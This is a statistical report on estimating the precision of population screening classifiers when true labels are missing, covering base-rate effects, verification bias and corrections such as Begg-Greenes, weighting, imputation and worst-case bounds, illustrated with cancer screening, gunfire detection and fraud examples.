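# Measuring the precision of population screening classifiers when true labels cannot be observed

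## What precision means when a whole population is screened

A screening classifier scores every member of a population and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Health services use such classifiers on mammograms to find cancers, police forces on street noise to find gunfire, and banks on payments to find fraud. An army may use one on the residents of a territory to find members of an armed group. In most of these uses the target is rare, so even a low error rate produces many wrong flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

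Published figures for the same classifier can be hard to reconcile. ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire, is 97 percent accurate according to its vendor, and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) upheld that figure. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* found that police had confirmed 13 percent of one month's alerts as shootings. The figures differ because they are shares of different things, which the following definitions distinguish.

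### The rates and the formula that joins them

A flag is a positive output of the classifier. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the screened population that is truly positive.

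Deciding whether a case is truly positive requires a reference standard, which is the test, investigation or judgement that people treat as the truth when they check a classifier. Verification means applying that standard to a case. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting checklist for studies of medical tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing the condition and reserves the term "gold standard" for one that makes no errors. Few reference standards are free of errors. Strictly speaking, a study of a single test therefore measures the test's agreement with the reference standard, as *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) describes, and how closely that agreement reflects accuracy depends on how good the standard is.

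Precision follows from the other three rates. True flags make up a share of the population equal to sensitivity times prevalence. False flags make up a share equal to (1 − specificity) times (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives this by applying Bayes' theorem to a flag.

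In a population of 1,000,000 people with a prevalence of 0.5 percent, 5,000 people are cases and 995,000 are not. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent correctly flags 4,500 of the cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the non-cases, or 9,950 people.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| Unflagged | 500 | 985,050 | 985,550 |
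| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,500 out of 14,450, or 31 percent, so more than two in three flags are wrong. Yet overall accuracy, the share of all people who are classified correctly, is 989,550 out of 1,000,000, or 99 percent.

Overall accuracy looks so good here because it is nearly equal to specificity. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives accuracy as sensitivity times prevalence plus specificity times (1 − prevalence). At a prevalence of 0.5 percent, sensitivity has a weight of 0.005 and specificity has a weight of 0.995. A classifier that flagged nobody would be 99.5 percent accurate in this population, which is more accurate than the classifier in the table.

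The phrase "false positive rate" is also easy to misread. In statistics it normally means 1 − specificity, the share of innocent people who are flagged, which here is 1 percent. Readers often take it to mean the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 69 percent. Anyone quoting such a rate should state the denominator.

### How prevalence moves precision

Keep the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, and change only how common the condition is among the million people screened:

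| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31.1% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

This is the base-rate effect. From the 10 percent row down, true flags fall in proportion to the number of cases, from 90,000 to 90. False flags rise only from 9,000 to 9,999, because at least nine in ten people are already non-cases.

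The top row matters because researchers often collect known cases and known non-cases separately, a design called case-control sampling, which lets them choose the prevalence in the test set. With equal numbers of each, this classifier would have a precision of 99 percent on the test set and 31 percent in the population, even if the classifier stayed the same and the developer did nothing dishonest. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from a precision figure measured on an artificially balanced test set until someone recalculates it for the prevalence in the field.

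Improving sensitivity does little to raise precision. If the classifier in the million-person example caught all 5,000 cases, precision would rise only from 31 to 33 percent. Raising specificity to 99.9 percent instead would bring precision to 82 percent. Because precision depends so heavily on specificity, it is risky to calculate it from laboratory figures. If specificity is known only to within half a percentage point either way, between 98.5 and 99.5 percent, precision could be anywhere from 23 to 47 percent.

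Even a classifier with very high specificity can have low precision when targets are rare. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considered a surveillance system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person and flags anyone who matches a suspicious profile on at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching any one attribute and about a 0.0226 percent chance of matching at least 15. Specificity is therefore nearly 99.98 percent, but a city of one million innocent people would still produce about 226 false flags. If the city also had 50 real targets and the system flagged all of them, precision would be about 18 percent.

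The same arithmetic applies when humans do the screening. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Abnormal Interpretations for 1,682,504 Screening Mammography Examinations from 2007* reports that radiologists gave an abnormal initial reading to 194,668 of 1,682,504 American screening mammograms from 2007 to 2013. Of those, 8,529 turned out to involve cancer, a precision of 4.4 percent. Such low precision may be acceptable at this stage because the usual next step is another look, but it would be harder to accept if the next step were surgery or an arrest.

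Sources disagree about how far sensitivity and specificity can be treated as constant when prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat both as stable for practical purposes. Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. The evidence favours Bossuyt and colleagues. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports that about one in three of 23 pooled analyses of test accuracy showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percent for each percentage point that prevalence rose.

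For rare conditions, a drift of that size changes little. If prevalence fell from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, the steepest drift would raise specificity from 99.0 to 99.2 percent, and precision at the lower prevalence would be 10 percent instead of 8. Differences in who is screened can matter much more. The same source cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure but by only 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure. The table therefore reliably shows the direction and rough size of the base-rate effect, but it is a poor guide to a system's exact precision in a new population.

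### Why the true label is missing

All of this arithmetic requires knowing who the 5,000 true cases are. In practice, the label may be missing for quite different reasons, and what would be needed to obtain it depends on the reason.

Often the true label is missing because nobody checked, since checking is expensive, painful or risky. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) cites a prostate cancer study in which 1,000 men had a rectal examination and a blood test, and only 145 met the criterion for the reference standard, an ultrasound examination with a biopsy. Biopsies could have given some evidence about whether the other 855 had cancer, but few people would biopsy hundreds of apparently healthy men just to complete the data. Sometimes checking is also physically impossible. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning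 diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) points out that a surgeon cannot biopsy a breast lesion when the scan shows no lesion. Where cost is the only obstacle, a modest random sample may be affordable even when checking everybody is not.

In other settings, acting on the flag hides the outcome or changes it. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem from his work as a consultant to a small-loans company whose loan officers had made all the past decisions. He could check whether a borrower had defaulted when the model was stricter than the officers, but when it was more lenient, there had been no loan and so there was no outcome to check. Researchers call such data selective labels, meaning outcomes that are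 seen only for cases on which an earlier decision went a certain way. Once a lender lets the classifier refuse applicants, the missing outcomes are exactly those of the flagged applicants, so the lender can no longer calculate the classifier's precision.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats intervention effects, where acting on a prediction changes the outcome, as a separate problem. Suppose a school flags a pupil as likely to fail and pays for a tutor, and the pupil passes. The flag is recorded as wrong, even though the pupil might have failed without the tutor. Spending more on record-keeping does not help with either problem. Someone would have to take no action on some flagged cases and observe the outcomes, which is tolerable for small loans but much less so for suspected tumours.

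Finally, the category may have no agreed test. The "toxicity" of online comments is a standard example. A company can pay people to rate comments, but Guerdan and colleagues note that such ratings can vary substantially with who does the rating, the context and the wording of the instructions. The ratings are a proxy for toxicity, and there is no separate record of toxicity to check them against. A classifier can therefore have a precision of 95 percent against one panel's ratings and a quite different precision against another's.

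Medicine has the same problem. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods for evaluating tests without a gold standard. It separates conditions that have no generally accepted standard from those where a good standard exists but not every patient receives it. This distinction can be unclear. De Groot and colleagues observe that appendicitis can be confirmed by checking the removed appendix for inflamed cells, or by waiting to see whether the patient recovers without surgery. The two methods will disagree about some patients, because the first detects inflammation and the second shows whether surgery was needed.

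### Which cases get checked

When only some cases receive the reference standard, the estimate of precision depends on how those cases were chosen. Verification bias is the error in an accuracy figure that arises because the verified cases differ from the unverified ones, and it affects some rates more than others.

Suppose investigators verify all 14,450 flagged people in the million-person example and a random one in a hundred of the unflagged. The unflagged sample will contain about 5 missed cases and 9,850 people without the condition. An analyst who computes the rates from the verified people only, without allowing for the sampling, gets a sensitivity of 4,500 out of 4,505, or 99.9 percent, when the true figure is 90 percent. Specificity comes out just under 50 percent instead of 99 percent. Precision is still 31 percent, because it depends only on flagged people, all of whom were verified.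 Verifying a random tenth of the flagged people would have given the same estimate on average, with a wider margin of error.

De Groot and colleagues state the general rule that predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test result, but not if it also depends on other information about the patient. For a classifier, the test result in this rule is the flag, not the score behind it. Reviewers who start with the highest scores and stop when the budget runs out are using only the classifier's output, but they will still overstate the precision of the flags as a whole if flags with higher scores are more often correct.

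Measured precision can be far too high when investigators choose which flags to check. Suppose they check the flags that look most promising, which include 80 percent of the true flags and 10 percent of the false ones. They check 3,600 true flags and 995 false ones, and report a precision of 78 percent for a system whose precision is 31 percent. True flags were eight times as likely to be checked as false ones, which multiplies the odds that a checked flag is right by eight. A large number of checks doesn't correct this error. With 4,595 checked flags, the usual 95 percent confidence interval extends little more than one percentage point either side of an estimate that is 47 points too high.

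This can happen without any dishonesty. Doctors press hardest for a biopsy when a scan looks bad, and fraud investigators prefer files that already contain a second suspicious transaction. Selection can also make the published precision too low, if the obvious cases go straight to treatment and only the doubtful ones get a formal check.

The mammography records contain a mild real example of this. Of 28,785 examinations with an abnormal final reading, 7,376 involved cancer, a precision of 25.6 percent. Among the 20,763 of these with a known biopsy, BCSC counts 5,945 cancers, or 28.6 percent. By subtraction, the other 8,022 examinations included 1,431 cancers, about 18 percent. Women with a known biopsy were more likely to have cancer, as one would expect, but they made up 72 percent of the flagged group, so the precision measured on them alone is only three points higher than the precision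 for the whole group. We can make this comparison because the consortium evidently learned of the remaining cancers in some other way, which most operators of screening systems cannot do.

Both kinds of selection occurred in the prostate study. The 855 men below the criterion had no biopsy, which is mainly a problem for sensitivity and specificity. Of the 145 men who met the criterion, 54 also had no biopsy, and de Groot and colleagues report that the reasons are unknown. If those men declined because they felt well, the precision measured among the other 91 is probably too high, but if they were too ill for the procedure, it may be too low.

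## Statistical corrections for cases that were never checked

Epidemiologists have worked since the 1970s on how to account for patients like the men in the prostate study who never had a biopsy. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, traces the problem to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who called it work-up bias. Begg and Greenes called it verification bias in 1983 and published the correction that many later methods build on. The problem was widespread at the time. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26 percent had verification bias that their investigators had not recognised, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

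The standard corrections use the checked cases to estimate what checking would have found in the rest. They can correct estimates of sensitivity and specificity even when some kinds of cases were checked far more often than others. They improve estimates of precision much less, as a small worked example shows.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

In Alonzo's example, 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. A test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 80 of the diseased people and 90 of the healthy ones. Investigators verify the disease status of all 170 flagged people and a tenth of the 830 unflagged.

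| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, diseased | 80 | 2 |
| Verified, healthy | 90 | 81 |
| Not verified | 0 | 747 |
| Total | 170 | 830 |

An analyst who uses only the 253 verified people gets a sensitivity of 80 out of 82, or 98 percent, and a specificity of 81 out of 171, or 47 percent. Both figures are distorted, but the precision of 80 out of 170, or 47 percent, is correct, as it was in the million-person example.

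Begg and Greenes repair the first two figures by working within each column of the table:

1. Of the 83 verified people without a flag, 2 were diseased, which is 2.4 percent.
2. Apply that share to all 830 unflagged people. This gives 20 diseased and 810 healthy.
3. Of the 170 verified people with a flag, 80 were diseased, which is 47 percent. Applied to all 170 flagged people, this gives 80 diseased and 90 healthy.
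4. Sensitivity is then 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80 percent, and specificity is 810 ÷ (810 + 90), or 90 percent.

In general, let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged people, and let p₁ and p₀ be the diseased shares among the verified people in each group. Then:

corrected sensitivity = p₁n₁ ÷ (p₁n₁ + p₀n₀)

corrected specificity = (1 − p₀)n₀ ÷ [(1 − p₀)n₀ + (1 − p₁)n₁]

The formulas use the observed precision, p₁, as a fixed input, so any error in p₁ remains after the correction.

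Published corrections often leave precision unchanged. *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy* applies the method to 200 patients screened for compression of the spinal cord in the neck. Doctors had MRI scans for 82.6 percent of the flagged patients and 19.8 percent of the unflagged. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 36.1 to 20.1 percent but did not change precision. The method assumes that the flagged patients without a scan, about one in six, resembled the flagged patients who had one, so the unchanged figure is not evidence that the precision was right.

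Precision is easier to estimate when the only unchecked cases are unflagged ones. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of ultrasound screening for rheumatic heart disease, corrected for people who screened negative and had no confirmatory scan. The correction lowered sensitivity from 78.8 to 55.6 percent and raised specificity from 89.5 to 96.5 percent. Precision stayed at 23.7 percent, and had little reason to change because it is calculated only from flagged cases.

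### How selective checking inflates precision

Of Alonzo's 170 flags, 80 are true. If investigators favour the promising flags, and so verify 90 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones, they check 72 true flags and 27 false ones. Observed precision is then 73 percent, while true precision is 47 percent.

The Begg-Greenes correction applies the 73 percent to all 170 flags, which gives 124 true flags instead of 80. Even if the sample of unflagged cases is perfectly representative, this error raises the sensitivity estimate from 80 to 86 percent and the specificity estimate from 90 to 95 percent.

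Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested several kinds of selection by simulation. They generated datasets of 10,000 cases and a classifier whose sensitivity, specificity and precision were all 75 percent. They then hid some true labels according to different rules and computed each rate from the remaining labels.

| Which labels remained visible | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity | Observed precision |
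|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Mostly cases that were hard to classify | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Mostly cases that were easy to classify | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| All negatives, half of the positives | 75% | 75% | 61% |
| All positives, half of the negatives | 75% | 75% | 86% |

The last two rows reverse the pattern in Alonzo's table. Whether a case is checked depends only on its true label, so the estimates of sensitivity and specificity remain correct but the estimate of precision is wrong. In the last row, the true odds that a flag is right are three to one, but the estimated odds are six to one, which gives the precision of 86 percent.

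Corbin and colleagues also corrected each observed figure by weighting, and recovered 75 percent every time, including in the last two rows. They could do this because they had written the selection rule and knew every case's probability of being visible. An investigator with real data has to estimate those probabilities, and whether that is possible depends on what was recorded about how cases were selected.

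### Weighting and imputation

Inverse probability weighting gives each checked case a weight equal to one divided by its probability of being checked. If investigators checked one in five cases of a certain kind, each checked case of that kind counts as five.

Suppose the 170 flags come from a payment fraud detection system, and investigators are more likely to check flags with high scores. The scores are recorded.

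| | High-score flags | Low-score flags |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 100 | 70 |
| Truly fraudulent (unknown to the investigators) | 70 | 10 |
| Checked | 90 | 14 |
| Checked and found fraudulent | 63 | 2 |

The raw precision among checked flags is 65 out of 104, or 62.5 percent. The correction counts each checked high-score flag as 100/90 of a flag and each checked low-score flag as 70/14, or five. The 63 frauds found among high-score flags become 70, and the 2 found among low-score flags become 10. That makes 80 true flags out of 170, which is the correct 47 percent. Unlike the basic Begg-Greenes formula, this correction changes precision, because it uses the score as well as whether a case was flagged. Applying Begg-Greenes separately to the high and low scores would give the same answer.

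Multiple imputation fills in the missing answers. A model fitted to the checked flags gives each unchecked flag a probability of being fraudulent, which here is 70 percent for the 10 high-score flags and one in seven for the 56 low-score flags. Each repetition draws an answer for every unchecked flag at random with those probabilities, then calculates precision as if every flag had been checked. Over many repetitions, the draws add an average of 7 high-score and 8 low-score frauds to the 65 already found, which again makes 80. The margin of error includes the spread between repetitions because the imputed answers are uncertain.

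Harel and Zhou claimed in 2006 that imputation is better than the older formula, but Alonzo recounts that de Groot and colleagues later found computational errors in that work and concluded that the two methods give similar results in simple settings. De Groot and colleagues preferred imputation where the reasons for missing checks were complicated or unknown. Its practical advantage is that it can use many recorded facts at once. For tests with continuous scores, Alonzo recommends a further refinement that combines a model of who gets checked with a model of who has the disease. In large samples, this method gives the right answer if either model is right.

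Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, applied multiple imputation to evaluating machine-learning classifiers. They trained classifiers on six public datasets, hid up to 30 percent of the test labels, and compared their estimates with the figures from the complete labels. When they hid 30 percent at random, the best version of their method missed the true precision by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 points when they ignored the unlabelled cases. The method needed good imputed probabilities, and the average error rose to 4.5 points when they assigned a probability of 50 percent to every missing label.

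Both methods need at least some checks of every kind of case. If the fraud investigators had checked no low-score flags, the weighting method would have had no low-score results to weight, and the model could only have extended the pattern from the high scores. Having very few checks makes the estimate unstable. With 14 low-score checks, one more fraud among them would raise the corrected precision from 47 to 50 percent.

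### When checkers act on hunches

Weighting and imputation, as described so far, both assume that labels are missing at random. This means that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case was checked does not depend on its true label. Despite the name, the assumption allows checking to be highly selective. In the fraud example, investigators checked high-score flags far more often than low-score ones, but among flags with similar scores they were no more likely to check a fraud than an honest payment.

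Suppose an investigator phones a cardholder, hears something odd, and opens a case without recording why. Within the high-score group, frauds are then more likely to be checked than honest payments, and weighting by score cannot correct for this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this kind of evidence "soft information" and gives interviews, free text and unlogged history as examples. Experienced staff are valuable largely because they notice such things, so the assumption that checks are random within a score group probably holds less well when the checkers have better instincts.

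The checked cases alone cannot show whether this assumption holds, because testing it requires the true labels of the unchecked cases. Occasionally a second source of information is available, as in one reanalysis of a breast cancer test.

El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, examined records of 1,820 breast tumours at a French cancer centre. In this procedure, a doctor draws cells from a lump with a thin needle and a specialist examines them under a microscope. The reference standard was histology, the examination of a piece of tissue. Of the 771 tumours with a negative needle test, only 139 had histology, and 24 of those were cancers. Doctors followed another 472 with breast imaging over 18 months and lost contact with the patients for the remaining 160.

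El Chamieh and colleagues estimated sensitivity at 97 percent when they accepted either histology or follow-up as the truth. When they accepted only histology and treated the true status of all other cases as missing, the estimate fell to 86 percent with the Begg-Greenes correction and 87 percent with multiple imputation. Specificity stayed close to 99.8 percent.

Judging by the study's own counts, the lower figures are probably no less biased than the higher ones, although El Chamieh and colleagues treat them as less biased. Cancer turned up in 17 percent of the 139 negatives that had histology, so the Begg-Greenes method assigned 109 cancers to the 632 that did not. At that rate, the 472 tumours under follow-up should have included about 82 cancers, but follow-up found only one. Imaging can miss a cancer, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them. More likely, doctors ordered histology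 after a negative needle test mainly when something else looked bad, so the 139 were far from typical. Multiple imputation had the same problem, although its model included the patient's age, tumour size and the grade of suspicion on imaging.

The same doubt applies to a heart study that Alonzo uses as an illustration. Of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound test of the heart under exertion, 78 went on to angiography, an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries. The Begg-Greenes correction lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 74 to 24 percent. But only 28 of the 407 patients with a negative test had angiography, and 15 of those 28 had coronary disease. The correction therefore assumes that more than half of all patients with a negative test had the disease. Doctors who send a patient for an invasive procedure after a negative test presumably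 have some other reason to suspect disease, and if so, 24 percent is too low.

A correction can therefore overshoot, leaving a figure further from the truth than the raw one. The assumption is safe when investigators choose which cases to check at random, with known probabilities. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for algorithms that search medical records. Corbin and colleagues make a related proposal for classifiers already in use. They simulated alerts that tell doctors not to order a laboratory test when its result is predictable. When doctors followed the alerts, only the results that were hard to predict could be observed, and a standard measure of the classifier's performance appeared as much as 20 percent worse than it was. Withholding a random 5 percent of the alerts and weighting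 the results from those cases recovered the true value.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the unchecked flags

An analyst who doesn't trust the missing-at-random assumption can drop it and calculate the range of precision that the data allow. Suppose a system produced n flags, investigators found t of them to be correct, and u flags remain unchecked. Precision is at least t ÷ n, which assumes every unchecked flag is wrong, and at most (t + u) ÷ n, which assumes every one is correct.

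In the example where investigators favoured the true flags, they checked 99 of 170 and found 72 to be true, which left 71 unchecked. The lower bound on precision, if none of the 71 are true, is 72 ÷ 170, or 42 percent. The upper bound, if all of them are true, is 143 ÷ 170, or 84 percent. The true precision of 47 percent is near the bottom of that range. The observed 73 percent is also within it, so the bounds alone don't prove that figure wrong, but they show how much it depends on what is assumed about the unchecked flags.

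The distance between the bounds is u ÷ n, the unchecked share of the flags. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves more generally that the range for an average widens in direct proportion to the share of missing outcomes, and that nobody can narrow it without further information or assumptions. More flags do not narrow the range if the unchecked share stays the same.

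If investigators chose which flags to check, checked 60 percent of them, and found that all of those were right, the lower bound on precision is still only 60 percent. To establish a precision of 90 percent without any assumption about the unchecked flags, they have to check at least 90 percent of all flags. The needle test meets this standard. Of its 842 positive results, 804 had histology and 803 of those were cancers, so precision was at least 95 percent even if the other 38 tumours were all harmless.

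Dervovic and Cashmore computed such bounds for their six datasets and dismissed them as too loose for practitioners to use. That objection is fair when someone is choosing between two similar models. It is weaker when a wrong flag can do serious harm, because decision-makers then need to know how wide the bounds are. Wide bounds are also a reason to change how flags are chosen for checking. If investigators had picked the same number of flags at random, 99 out of 170, their estimate would have been accurate to within about six percentage points.

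### Sensitivity analysis between the extremes

The bounds treat all possibilities alike, including implausible ones. A sensitivity analysis (unrelated to the sensitivity of a test) varies the doubtful assumption over a plausible range and shows how the result changes.

Zhou extended the Begg-Greenes method in this way in 1993. His version needs one extra number for the flagged group, the ratio of the chance that investigators checked a true flag to the chance that they checked a false one. Dividing the odds among the checked flags by that ratio gives the odds that a flag is right. In the running example, the checked flags have odds of 72 to 27, or 2.67.

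| Chance of checking a true flag, relative to a false one | Precision of all 170 flags |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 64% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 3.63 | 42% |

A ratio of 1 corresponds to the missing-at-random assumption, and the true ratio here is 3. The first and last rows match the worst-case bounds because no ratio outside that range is compatible with 71 unchecked flags. The table also shows that most flags are right unless true flags were more than 2.67 times as likely to be checked as false ones. People who know how the checkers work can argue about whether that is plausible.

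The weakness is that the analyst must supply the ratio, which Alonzo notes investigators rarely know and may find hard to estimate. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), a tutorial that first appeared in a journal in 2022, describes two ways to handle an unknown ratio. Analysts can run Zhou's method with a range of ratios to get a range of estimates. Bayesian versions put a probability distribution on the ratio and return a single estimate with an interval, but when the data contain little information about the ratio, the estimate depends heavily on the distribution the analyst chose.

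Kosinski and Barnhart proposed plotting every pair of sensitivity and specificity values consistent with the data, and called the resulting set the test ignorance region. For the stress echocardiogram, filling in the missing answers in every possible way gives a sensitivity anywhere between 10 and 83 percent. That range is wide, but the region still excludes the uncorrected pair, a sensitivity of 74 percent with a specificity of 65 percent. Any set of answers that makes sensitivity 74 percent leaves so few ill people among the 379 unchecked negatives that specificity must be at least 91 percent.

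Other methods try to estimate how verification depends on true disease status instead of assuming it. *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (2024) fits one model for who has the disease and another, which includes disease status, for who gets verified. This can work if both models have the right form. But the true status of unverified people is unknown, so the method relies on assumptions about the models' form where it would normally rely on data. It would be unwise to base a claim of high precision on those assumptions alone.

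### Too few missed cases

Corrections can also fail when the missing-at-random assumption holds. A good screening test misses few cases, and investigators check few of the people it does not flag, so the corrected sensitivity may depend on a handful of patients.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) begins with a hypothetical study of 500 patients. Imaging flags 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. The corrected sensitivity is 57 percent. It would be 77 percent if 2 of the 40 had cancer instead of 5, 87 percent if 1 did, and 100 percent if none did.

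They then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, of whom about 10 percent had the disease. Their measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, and they fixed the true value at 0.750. The chance of verification rose with the score, from 0.6 percent in the lowest tenth to 34 percent in the highest, and depended on nothing else. Five repetitions on the same 5,000 people gave these results:

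| Verified people with below-median scores | Cases found among them | Corrected area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.690 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.852 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.550 |
| 61 | 0 | 0.812 |
| 65 | 3 | 0.790 |

Depending on luck, a study could report the same test as nearly useless or very good. The number of cases found doesn't explain why some runs gave higher results than others, since two runs with 2 cases each gave 0.550 and 0.690. Where the cases fall in the range of scores probably matters more. In the lowest tenth of scores, about 3 in 500 people are verified, so a single case found there stands for about 170 cases.

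Over 2,000 repetitions the corrected values averaged 0.758, so the method has almost no bias, but individual results varied widely. The middle 95 percent ran from 0.577 to 0.860, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 77 percent of the time. Verifying 60 percent of people instead of 10 percent narrowed the range to between 0.713 and 0.786. But when Cronin and Vickers kept the 60 percent and verified almost nobody with a low score, the range widened again, to between 0.552 and 0.819, so the total number of checks was a poor guide to how reliable the result was.

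Corrected sensitivity can be unstable when investigators find few missed cases. Cronin and Vickers cite a cervical cancer study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent. Investigators had verified 122 of the women and found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70 percent. By contrast, the estimate from a heart study with 32 missed cases was fairly stable. Its corrected sensitivity was 65 percent, and would have been 68 percent with 25 missed cases or 62 percent with 40.

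More recent estimators can still underestimate sensitivity in small studies. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, rebuild a full-sized study by drawing repeatedly from the verified patients, favoring the kinds of patient that investigators seldom verified. In simulations with 1,000 patients, their two new estimators averaged within one percentage point of the true sensitivity, as did Begg-Greenes and ordinary weighting. With 200 patients, a prevalence of 10 percent and a true sensitivity of 90 percent, these four methods averaged 83 or 84 percent, and multiple imputation averaged 78 to 80 percent.

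Part of that shortfall comes from the simulation's set-up, which discarded every dataset without a missed case. As a result, even complete verification averaged only about 87 percent. One of the two new estimators also changes the proportion of diseased people in the rebuilt sample, so precision can't be read directly from that sample.

A corrected estimate may still be very imprecise. Arifin and Yusof applied correction methods to data from an old study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the study's 900 patients had a biopsy. Correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 79 to 29 percent, and weighting gave a 95 percent interval of 18 to 55 percent.

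This weakness does not affect precision, because missed cases are all among the people who were not flagged. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference by reanalysing a prostate cancer study in which 403 men from the general population had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. Doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive, and 166 men had one. Correction raised the specificity of MRI from 51 to 79 percent with every method used, while its sensitivity stayed close to 88 percent under the Begg-Greenes method.

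That second result depends on one man's biopsy. Of the 221 men with three negative tests, only he had a biopsy, because a computer reading of his scan had flagged a lesion. The corrected totals imply that the biopsy found no significant cancer, so the Begg-Greenes correction assigned none to the other 220. If the biopsy had found significant cancer, the same formula would have counted all 220 as having it, and the estimated sensitivity of MRI would have been below 10 percent.

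The precision of MRI was 15.9 percent among the men who had biopsies, and between 14.4 and 16.4 percent after the various corrections. MRI flagged 97 men, and only 9 of them withdrew before a biopsy, so the worst-case bounds on its precision are 14 and 24 percent, whatever biopsies of those 9 men would have found.

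## Estimating precision without a trustworthy label

The corrections for unchecked cases require some cases whose true status is known. Sometimes there are none, because the only available check makes mistakes or because no check exists. Statisticians can still estimate precision, but they have to replace the missing labels with an assumption. When the target is rare, a small error in that assumption can greatly change the estimate.

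### Working back from the flag rate

The operator of a screening classifier always knows its flag rate, the share of the population that it flags. It is the denominator of the precision formula:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen rearranged this to estimate prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

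In the million-person example the classifier flagged 14,450 people, a flag rate of 1.445 percent. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, the estimator returns the correct prevalence of 0.5 percent, and the precision formula then gives 31 percent. The same flags give very different answers if the assumed specificity is slightly off:

| Assumed specificity | Implied prevalence | Implied precision |
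|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.06% | 66% |
| 99.3% | 0.83% | 52% |
| 99.0% | 0.50% | 31% |
| 98.7% | 0.16% | 10% |
| 98.5% | −0.06% | impossible |

Specificity again affects the estimated precision far more than sensitivity does. Assuming a sensitivity of 70 percent instead of 90 changes the estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A validation study with 4,200 known non-cases would estimate specificity to within about 0.3 percentage points, but precision could still be anywhere from 10 to 52 percent.

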